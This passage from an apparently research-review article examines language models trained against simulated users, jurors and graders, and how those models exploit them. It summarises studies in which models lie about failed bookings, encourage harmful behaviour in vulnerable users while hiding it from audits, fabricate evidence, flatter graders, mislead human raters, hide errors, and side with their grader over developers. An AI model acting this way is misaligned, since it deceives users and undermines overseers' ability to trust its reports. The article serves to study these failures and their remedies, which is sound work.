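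El and Zou repeated the training with simulated audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, but invented numbers in campaign statements didn't increase on average. On social media, the change ranged from a 25% fall to a 77% rise. Describing the simulated audience differently doesn't change real voters and readers, so at least some of these changes probably reflect the simulator more than people.

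In one example, a pitch written after text feedback praised the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case, although the product description named no material. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitch. Real shoppers with the same information couldn't have known the detail was made up either, so the simulator may well have predicted the purchase correctly. Buyers would lose out later if the case turned out to be made of something else.

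Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds. In each round, the current model talked with simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or down, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization updated the model on these ratings. When a booking tool returned an error, users who were told about it tended to give a thumbs down, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real customer can't see the failed tool call and would presumably be pleased until the day of the flight, so the simulated ratings were plausibly accurate but came too early to reflect the missing booking.

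In another task, simulated users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior. The model learned to encourage them while still giving the other users proper advice. The rarity of vulnerable users didn't prevent this because the policy's probabilities depend on the prompt. Harmful answers scored higher in conversations with vulnerable users, and training could make such answers more common there without changing the answers to anyone else. This makes the behavior hard to find in an audit. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

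Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerability into their simulated users and tested no real ones. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to find a weakness in a small minority of users. It doesn't measure how many real people would reward such answers, and the researchers argue only that some would.

### Persuasive framing

El and Zou did test one of their models on people. They showed 49 pairs of sales pitches to 38 participants and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the pitch from the Llama model trained with text feedback 56.2% of the time. The simulated audience had chosen that model's pitches 55.9% of the time, so the prediction was almost exactly right. (The reported p-value treats all 925 answers as independent although they concern only 49 pairs, so it overstates the certainty.)

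The test provides little evidence about deception, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches, and a random set of 49 would contain about one flagged pitch. People must have preferred the trained model mainly for its honest pitches. The simulator therefore seems to have predicted people's preferences correctly for this kind of framing, though nobody measured whether the buyers would have been better off.

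There is no such check for political framing. The share of campaign statements with populist language rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama, and it rose with both simulated audiences. A typical change was from calling a candidate a defender of the Constitution to attacking the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. Real voters might respond as the simulated audiences did, or they might be put off.

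Training on a simulated person's opinion doesn't always push a model toward emotional appeals. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained 3-billion-parameter models to change another model's mind on debate topics. Their method gives the persuader a list of likely objections and an estimate of how firmly the other side holds each. After training, the Qwen version made more concessions, sought common ground more often, answered more objections in advance, and used less rhetoric and social pressure. GPT-4o labeled these tactics by type, but nobody checked whether the persuader's "evidence" was real, so an audit like this would have counted the invented confession at the Old Bailey as evidence.

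Han and colleagues also trained persuaders without the extra information, and these grew repetitive. The Qwen version shifted its training partner's opinion by 14.7 points on average, up from 8.4 before training. With an unfamiliar Llama model as the target, the shift grew from 5.4 to 12.9 points, but with Microsoft's Phi-4 it fell from 21.5 to 16.2. Arguments that work on one simulated person can evidently work less well on another, although a second persuader, built on Llama, improved with all three targets. Human experts who read 100 of the conversations correctly inferred the target's stated opinion in 78% of them. This confirms that the target's ratings fit what it had said, but it doesn't show that the same arguments would have persuaded a person.

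Unlike these experiments, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of rhetoric by keeping an answer fixed and changing only the explanation attached to it. In the study, 14 language models judged answers to questions about pictures, charts and medical images. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers. With a plain justification they rejected 29.7%, and adding rhetoric from 41 persuasion techniques made no difference on average (29.9%). Across the techniques, the amount of rhetoric did not correlate with the effect, and generic filler made the judges slightly stricter. The effect came from plausible reasons that fitted the particular question.

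With a plain justification, the judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. They accepted more answers overall, but their ability to tell right from wrong hardly changed. When training compares outputs with each other, this leniency would largely cancel out if every output came with an explanation, but it matters when only some do. Without explanations, the judges accepted 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong ones. Adding a plain justification to the wrong answers raised their acceptance rate to 70.3%, closing about two-thirds of the gap with unexplained correct answers. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected wrong answers more often when these had explanations.

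Because the answers stayed the same, each additional wrong answer the judge accepted is an error by the judge. Cai and colleagues had people rate only the explanations' readability and coherence, so it is unknown whether people shown the same explanations would make the same errors.

### Wording aimed at the model's habits

The trained prosecutors also began telling the juror what number to report. In the stolen bag case, the prosecutor said the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%". The 8B model's argument to another juror put the probability at "98% or higher". Some arguments just urged the juror to update its belief. Unlike a real juror, the simulated juror is prompted for a single decimal number, so an argument that states a probability supplies what the juror has to write next.

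This is the most likely case of simulator exploitation in the study because the tactic closely fits the simulator's output format, but it is not proven. Suggested numbers can also influence people, and the correlation with the juror's belief might come from other parts of the same arguments. Wei and colleagues do not report deleting the sentence and asking the juror again, which would show whether it has any effect, or asking human jurors, which would show whether the effect is specific to the model.

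In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added single sentences to wrong solutions of mathematics problems and had language models grade the solutions from 0 to 5. One of the most effective sentences told the grader that it had consistently supported this kind of reasoning in the past. A teacher would know whether that was true, but a language model normally has no memory of earlier grading. Across four graders and six sets of problems, sentences of this type raised the average score in 22 of 24 cases, by an average of 3.55% in those 22, which would turn a 3.6 into about 3.7. The largest rise was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, with the old GPT-3.5-turbo. Appeals to pity raised the score in only 7 cases.

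Flattering the grader can't make a wrong solution right, so the simulator's error is certain here. The error is small, but training can amplify its effect. By the KL formula, a sentence that starts in 1% of outputs and adds 0.13 points would reach 12% with $\beta = 0.05$ and 87% with $\beta = 0.02$. Hwang and colleagues didn't train a policy, so they didn't observe this increase.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A judge model compared each prediction with the real reply and gave up to one point each for similar meaning and for including all the information. Training raised the total to about 1.4, or 1.8 when the model reasoned before answering. Human annotators then compared the model's replies with the real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the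 untrained model's replies in 36.5% of comparisons, but never preferred those of the models trained on the judge's scores.

These replies had become long and full of needless affirmations and side details. A reply that mentions many things is more likely to include whatever the judge is looking for. The judge was clearly wrong about these replies, and people weren't fooled by them. The task was to imitate people, so training simulated users this way carries the same risk. Training the model directly on what people had said worked much better, and annotators preferred its replies 47% to 50% of the time.

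Han and colleagues' scoring rule corrects for one such habit, agreeing with everything. They ask the target to rate its agreement with a claim and, separately, with the opposite claim, then subtract one rating from the other. A target that agrees equally with both gets the neutral score of 0.5. The rule doesn't correct for a false claim that leads the target to accept one side and reject the other.

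### Could the prosecutor recognize its own inventions?

An invented claim could be a deliberate lie, or the model might have failed to notice that the claim isn't in the evidence. To find out which, Wei and colleagues took 100 invented claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models from all three stages whether each claim was true. In one version of the question, the model had only the case and the evidence, with no role to play. In the other, the model played the prosecutor again, and just before the argument that contained the claim, the judge interrupted with a question it had to answer truthfully.

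Models recognized fabrications from late in training more easily, so the fabrications had become more blatant. But models from late in training were worse at recognizing any given set of fabrications, and all the models did worse in the role of prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication comes from a failure to recognize it. The answers given in the prosecutor's role are ambiguous, though, because a model trained to win convictions might call a fabrication true to help its case, and the test would count this lie as a failure to recognize the fabrication. Answers given without a role are stronger evidence, although they still can't show what the model recognized while writing the claim.

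In another experiment, Wei and colleagues got better evidence about the cause by adding a second training objective that taught the prosecutor to tell real evidence from fabrications, including real items with one detail changed. The prosecutor became nearly perfect at this but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. If it had been fabricating evidence mainly because it couldn't recognize fabrications, that number should have dropped. The number covers all 11 tactics, so it could hide a small drop in fabrication, but the prosecutor seems to have kept inventing evidence mostly because doing so earned reward.

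### Instructions, demonstrations and penalties

Defining every tactic in the prompt and forbidding the misaligned ones reduced their use only a little, by 6.2% in the untrained 4B model and 13.8% in the untrained 8B model. Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 614 games without any misaligned tactics before starting reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on games played by GPT-5.4-mini reduced misaligned tactics by 45.1% in the 4B model and 16.4% in the 8B model, while fine-tuning on games the models had played themselves reduced them by 19.2% and 27.2%. Further training on the juror's belief quickly brought the tactics back, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini kept some advantage.

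In the written reasoning for an assault trial, one prosecutor listed the forbidden tactics, including false claims. In the argument that followed, the prosecutor quoted a threatening letter that wasn't in the evidence, dated it November 1, 1849, and placed it a week before the assault, even though the assault took place on November 3.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues kept the instructions in the prompt, subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misaligned tactic the auditor found in a game, and trained for 200 steps.

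| Starting point for training with the penalty | Misaligned tactics, 4B | Misaligned tactics, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's games | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The more honest prosecutors were less persuasive than those trained without any safeguard, which had increased the belief shift by 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model. Still, the prosecutors that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's games ended with a balance of persuasion and misaligned tactics comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The safeguards ranked similarly when DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced Qwen as the juror.

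The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts, perhaps partly because of its design. A tactic is worth using if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The penalty counts each type of tactic only once per game, so a prosecutor who has invented one claim can add five more without further penalty.

The auditor that set the penalty also measured the improvement, so the prosecutors could have learned phrasings it overlooks. The human review gives some reassurance, because it included games from penalized prosecutors after 100 training steps and found few mistakes, but it didn't cover the final models, which had trained for another 100 steps.

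Williams and colleagues had already seen a policy get around a safeguard of this kind. Mixing general safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of it, had little effect on the harmful behavior. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each update. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the filter let many of these conversations through.

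## Comparison with exploited reward models and human raters

Policies exploited reward models and human raters before developers began using simulated consequences in training. Researchers have studied these older cases more systematically. For reward models, they have measured how the true outcome changes as a policy moves away from its starting point.

### The reward-model curve

Asking people to rate outputs throughout training is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true outcome. The gold model picked the better output in 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices, and then optimized a policy against each one. They used either reinforcement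 learning without a KL penalty or *best-of-n* selection, in which the policy writes $n$ outputs and the reward model picks one.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting version, and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ means faster early improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The policy returns to its starting quality at twice the peak distance with best-of-n, and at about 2.7 times with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues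 chose the best-of-n formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

If the errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, as in the best-of-100 example, the gold score would have kept rising instead of declining.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit every reward model size, and only $\beta$ changed. If $\alpha$ is 1, for example, cutting $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak gold score from $d = 2.7$ to 4.5 and raises it by 32%. The amount of training data also mattered, but its effect was less regular. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not.

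Two results were less expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, since policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

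### Later work on the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true outcome. A quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula. The shape isn't universal, however, since *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes conditions under which the true reward rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

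Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the missing formula for data. In their model, the quality of each possible response follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The policy can learn about quality only from $M$ comparisons, and its KL divergence from the start can be at most $K$. They prove that average quality can then rise by at most

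$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Moving the policy further than the data support brings no guaranteed benefit. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies raising $K$ by only about 0.7.

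Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the best gold score was almost exactly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$). A plain logarithm fit nearly as well (0.990), and a straight line in $M$ fit much worse (0.571). The experiment is good evidence that extra data bring sharply diminishing returns, but the researchers only selected or reweighted the starting policy's outputs and didn't train a policy.

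Training against a language model that checks answers against a list of criteria produces the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A judge that is too strict by a constant amount can't cause this divergence, but one whose strictness varies with answer style could. The policy's late answers had also become more alike and template-like, which supports exploitation.

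Judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict are the reward models most like a consequence simulator, because their score depends on text they generate first. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to pick the better of two stories, some with written reasoning and some without. On a fixed set of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. But when the judges were used to train policies, those without reasoning produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

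This doesn't show that written reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge were trained differently. The gold judge also answered without reasoning, which may have favored judges that did the same. When another language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the resulting policies, it preferred the story from the policy trained without a reasoning judge 42 times, which is close to chance. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) also found that reasoning evaluators were better at choosing among up to 64 answers, although the policy didn't change in response to their choices. It is clearer that accuracy on a fixed set of examples doesn't reliably predict whether an evaluator will stay accurate during training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy on the best responses matters most, and average accuracy on ordinary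 responses can hide errors on the best ones.

### No curve yet for consequence simulators

Robot simulators have the same problem. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), every fine-tuned copy of a simulator predicted the robot's motion better than the original, yet policies trained in most of the copies were worse. The failed policies had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the simulator's training data than a successful one. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that robot-arm simulators overestimated weak policies the most, which made good and bad policies look more alike than they were.

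Nobody appears to have fitted a curve like Gao and colleagues' to a consequence simulator for robots or language. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how errors in predicted events and rewards affect a policy's results, but it assumes how these errors shrink with more data and doesn't measure exploitation. The closest measurements are the overestimation that Lin and colleagues recorded at several training steps and the rise and fall that *LOGIGEN* found with an unfamiliar simulated user. Neither study relates these changes to KL divergence or the simulator's size.

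Cost is one likely reason. Lin and colleagues' real experiments cost about $200 each, so running four proposals for each of their 60 held-out left-to-right situations would cost about $48,000 per checkpoint. Testing ten checkpoints for each of five simulators would cost about $2.4 million. A cheaper study could copy Gao and colleagues' design, using a strong simulator in place of reality and weaker ones for training, but it would miss any error that the strong simulator shares with the weaker ones.

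### People who approved wrong answers

Reward models learn from people's ratings, so a policy that exploits a reward model may learn to exploit people too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reward came from a reward model trained on human judgments, either of such arguments or of ordinary chatbot replies. In the other, a language model wrote programs and was rewarded for each program that passed the two simplest available tests. This reward imitated how people check code, because a pilot study had found that people relied on a few simple tests of their own.

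Wen and colleagues had 45 people judge outputs from before and after training, giving them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model for chatbot replies | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

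After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the models were correct barely more often. In the first row, people did worse than chance after training. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more, so they hadn't become careless.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

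When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The flawed reward was therefore probably the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The models had learned from an automatic score, but what they learned also misled the people in the study, who had never supplied the reward. People with more time or expertise might have caught more of the errors.

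### What the rater cannot see

A rater can also misjudge an outcome because part of it is hidden. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a failed installation leaves the same empty log as no attempt.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failure with a visible error −1, a hidden failure −1.5 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Installing normally is then worth 0 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth −0.25. A person who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent never tried, so they value that outcome at −0.3 on average. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.35, so training favors it. It would look worse than a normal installation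 only if the person put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds.

In general, let $G(s)$ be the true value of a course of events $s$, and let $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ be the value a person expects after seeing only part of it. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as

$$E^{+}(s) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big),$$

and the underestimation error $E^{-}$ as the same expression with the two values swapped. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy, if it has both a higher average $E^{+}$ and a higher average $G_{\text{obs}}$. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

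"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, *overjustification* or both. Overjustification means sacrificing real value to correct a person's underestimate, for instance by filling the log with unwanted detail to prove that an installation worked. The proof uses the fact that average apparent value equals average true value plus average overestimation ($E^{+}$) minus average underestimation ($E^{-}$). Compared with the truly best policy, the one that looks best has higher apparent value and lower true value, so its average $E^{+}$ must be higher, its average $E^{-}$ lower, or both.

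The dishwasher that Liang and colleagues' assistant left out fits this theory, since the evaluator in hindsight simulation saw only the purchase and therefore overrated it. But the theorem assumes that what the person sees depends only on the state of the world. Lang and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that report on their own results, such as an asset manager that assures clients their money is growing. A simulator that takes the policy's claims as input is closer to that excluded case, because it may show the evaluator a successful delivery simply because the policy promised one.

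### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behavior in check.

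Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. An agreeable answer can do well on these measures and on the new reward, so the trial shared a weakness with the reward. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

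This evidence is valuable because it comes from a deployed system and OpenAI is describing its own mistake. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison without the new reward. Training had already produced a similar pattern in Williams and colleagues' 2024 experiments, where the reward came entirely from simulated users' ratings.

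### Models that side with their grader

A policy can exploit an evaluator without knowing anything about it, but with long training a model may also learn to act on what it knows about how its outputs are scored. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training.

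Researchers made two copies of each model version and fine-tuned them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the process that scores outputs, rewards finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. These preferences were swapped in the other copy's documents. Both copies then received a coding task in which they could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish.

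In a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%, so the grader's supposed preference made a difference of 78 percentage points. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points. The tendency to follow the grader over users or developers also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, though more clearly in some than in others. In a separate test, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behavior toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 points on average, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

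These results don't describe the released o3, which also had safety training, and none of the models was trained on a consequence simulator. If training on simulated rewards had the same effect, changing simulators would be a weaker safeguard, because a model that can work out what the new simulator rewards could keep earning high scores even after phrases that exploited only the old one stopped working.

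### Reward models, people and simulators compared

| | Reward model | Human rater | Consequence simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the score | The output | The output and any results the person sees | The events predicted to follow the output |
| Features that can shift the error | Length, format, phrasing, false claims | False claims, flattery, hidden failures, work that is hard to check | Any wording the simulator, simulated user or evaluator reads, and the proposed action itself |
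| Buildup of errors over steps | None if one score covers the whole output | Little within one rating | Likely when later events depend on earlier ones |
| Grounds for the score | Usually unreadable, though some judges write out reasons | People can explain, but may misjudge their own reasons | Predicted events are readable, but why the simulator predicted them usually isn't |
| Correction or replacement | Retrain on new ratings | Give people more time, training or information | Add real results to the prompt, or use another model |
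| Check against reality | New ratings, or real results where these exist | Expert review, or waiting for the result | Carrying out the action |

Replacing a simulator is technically as easy as calling a different model, and a developer can correct one by adding records to its prompt. A company can't replace its users, and changing how people judge takes time. But replacing a simulator helps less if the new model makes the same mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that errors can carry over between judges from different model families.

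The cost of a check varies widely. The judge that Yang and colleagues used for testing cost 20 times as much per word as the one used for training, which is affordable if it runs only occasionally. Wen and colleagues paid people $1.50 or $3 for each judgment of an answer. Both kinds of check provide a second opinion, whereas one of Lin and colleagues' experiments provides the actual result for $200. When actual results are cheap, as they are for a program with a good set of tests, developers can train on them directly and don't need a simulator. Simulators are therefore most useful when actual results are expensive, which also makes it expensive to find the simulators' errors.

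### Testable predictions and extra places for wording to act

The best argument for simulators over reward models is that a rollout predicts events that can be checked. When a reward model scores an answer 4.2 out of 5, the score can only be checked against another rating. But if a rollout describes a television arriving with 8K, someone can order the television and see whether it has 8K. A failed prediction also shows where the error is, for example in what the customer did or what the shop delivered.

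However, many predictions are about frequencies, which a single case can't confirm or refute. If 60% of simulated customers ask about the resolution, estimating the share of real customers who ask to within 10 percentage points takes a sample of about 100. A prediction about how satisfied someone will feel is even harder to check, because the only evidence is another rating.

The opposing argument is that a reward model scores an output once, while a simulation may expose it to a simulated customer, a world simulator and an evaluator, each of which can respond differently to the wording. Small errors can also build up over several turns. Suppose a simulated customer has a 10% chance of raising an objection in each of ten turns, and a reassuring phrase wrongly lowers this to 8%. The share of conversations without any objection then rises from 35% to 43%. The television marketplace, with its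 single purchase, gives errors little opportunity to build up.

Whether a simulator is better than a reward model depends on whether anyone checks its predictions against real outcomes. Lin and colleagues used 100 real runs during training to keep their simulator's rankings better than chance, which they could not have done with a score that predicted nothing measurable. If nobody checks the rollouts, a policy has more places to exploit than it would in a single score, and the rollouts' detail may make a developer more confident in wrong predictions.

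### Simulated users and human weaknesses

Simulated users have weaknesses that real people lack. In customer-service tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once, cooperate when the agent made mistakes, and never become truly frustrated. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) reports that simulated users often agree with an assistant's errors, which training can exploit.

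A more realistic simulated user would have fewer of these faults, but it would also copy people's weaknesses more faithfully. If people accept invented evidence when they have only three minutes to check it, an accurate simulation of them would too. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this is a practical concern, because a policy learned to mislead people even when it was trained with a reward model that only roughly imitated human judgment.

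The two kinds of weakness also differ in how easily developers notice them. Real users would probably find a sentence that works only on language models odd or annoying, so a small trial could reveal it. If the sentence also works on people, developers may see it as an improvement in the same trial, as apparently happened in the user trial of the GPT-4o update. Making a simulated user more realistic can therefore remove the exploits that are easiest to spot and leave those that people approve of. To find the remaining exploits, developers need to measure what happens to people after they act on the advice, or have experts check the answers without a time limit.

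## Experiments on remedies

Most remedies try to make predicted results safer to train on. Developers can keep the policy's wording out of the simulator's prompt, add real results for the policy's current outputs, vary the simulated users or penalize misleading tactics. They can also combine several simulators, limit how far training goes, retrain or rescale the simulator, or stop rewarding predicted results. Some of the evidence on these last options is indirect, because it comes from reward models or from tasks without a consequence simulator.

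### Penalizing disagreement

If simulators make different mistakes, an output that some of them overrate will get scattered scores. Training can then use the reward

$$R(y) = \operatorname{mean}_i R_i(y) - k \cdot \operatorname{sd}_i R_i(y),$$

where $R_i(y)$ is simulator $i$'s score for output $y$, sd is the standard deviation across simulators, and $k$ sets how much disagreement costs.

Suppose five simulators score a slick answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and all of them score an honest answer 0.55. The slick answer has the higher mean, 0.60 to 0.55. But its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so subtracting $k$ standard deviations from the mean with $k = 1$ lowers its reward to about 0.35, while the honest answer's stays at 0.55. Any $k$ above 0.2 puts the honest answer ahead. So would using the median or the lowest score, which are 0.5 and 0.3 for the slick answer. However,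 if all five simulators share the error and score the slick answer 0.8, the penalty is zero and the slick answer gets the higher reward.

Most errors probably occur in some simulators but not others. The reassuring phrase from the theory section starts in 1% of answers. If it adds 0.3 to the simulated reward, training with $\beta = 0.05$ raises that share to 80%. The table gives the phrase's final share when only some of five simulators add the 0.3 and all five otherwise agree.

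| Simulators that overrate the phrase | Rewarding the mean | Rewarding the mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 27% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 55% | 10% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% |

Even plain averaging helps a lot when few simulators share the error, because a phrase's odds grow exponentially with its bonus. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a general version of this for reward models. The true reward lost to a flawed score grows exponentially with the size of the error divided by the KL coefficient. If the models' errors average out to zero, training on their mean score approaches the result of training on the true reward as more models are added. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share.

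The penalty can hold back good ideas too, because the simulators' predictions about them also differ. A real improvement worth 0.3 would likewise stall at 1.9% if only three of the five simulators predicted it. Sampling five rollouts from one simulator does not replace using five simulators, because an error that recurs in every rollout produces no spread.

### Ensembles of reward models

The experiments behind this idea used reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models, but trained groups of five reward models on the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The models in each group differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the judgments to imitate disagreement among human raters.

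The experiment compared three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models, which were the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the gold score never declined under the lowest-score or variance-penalized rules, but it declined under the mean when the judgments were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's with clean judgments, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

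In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, but preventing it also took a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the gold score. The policy kept more of its real improvement with the ensemble because the penalty was 20 times weaker.

The multiple of the variance that is subtracted has to suit the scale of the scores. The slick answer's variance is only 0.064. Subtracting 0.5 times the variance, the multiple that Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-n, would leave the slick answer with a reward of 0.57, which is still higher than the honest answer's. The standard deviation avoids this problem because it is in the same units as the scores.

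Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic about ensembles. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, which gave them 25 reward models. All 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Reward models from the same pretraining run were more likely to share an error, so ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds worked better than a single reward model.

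Neither kind of ensemble eliminated exploitation. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. Every member of the ensemble gave these outputs high scores.

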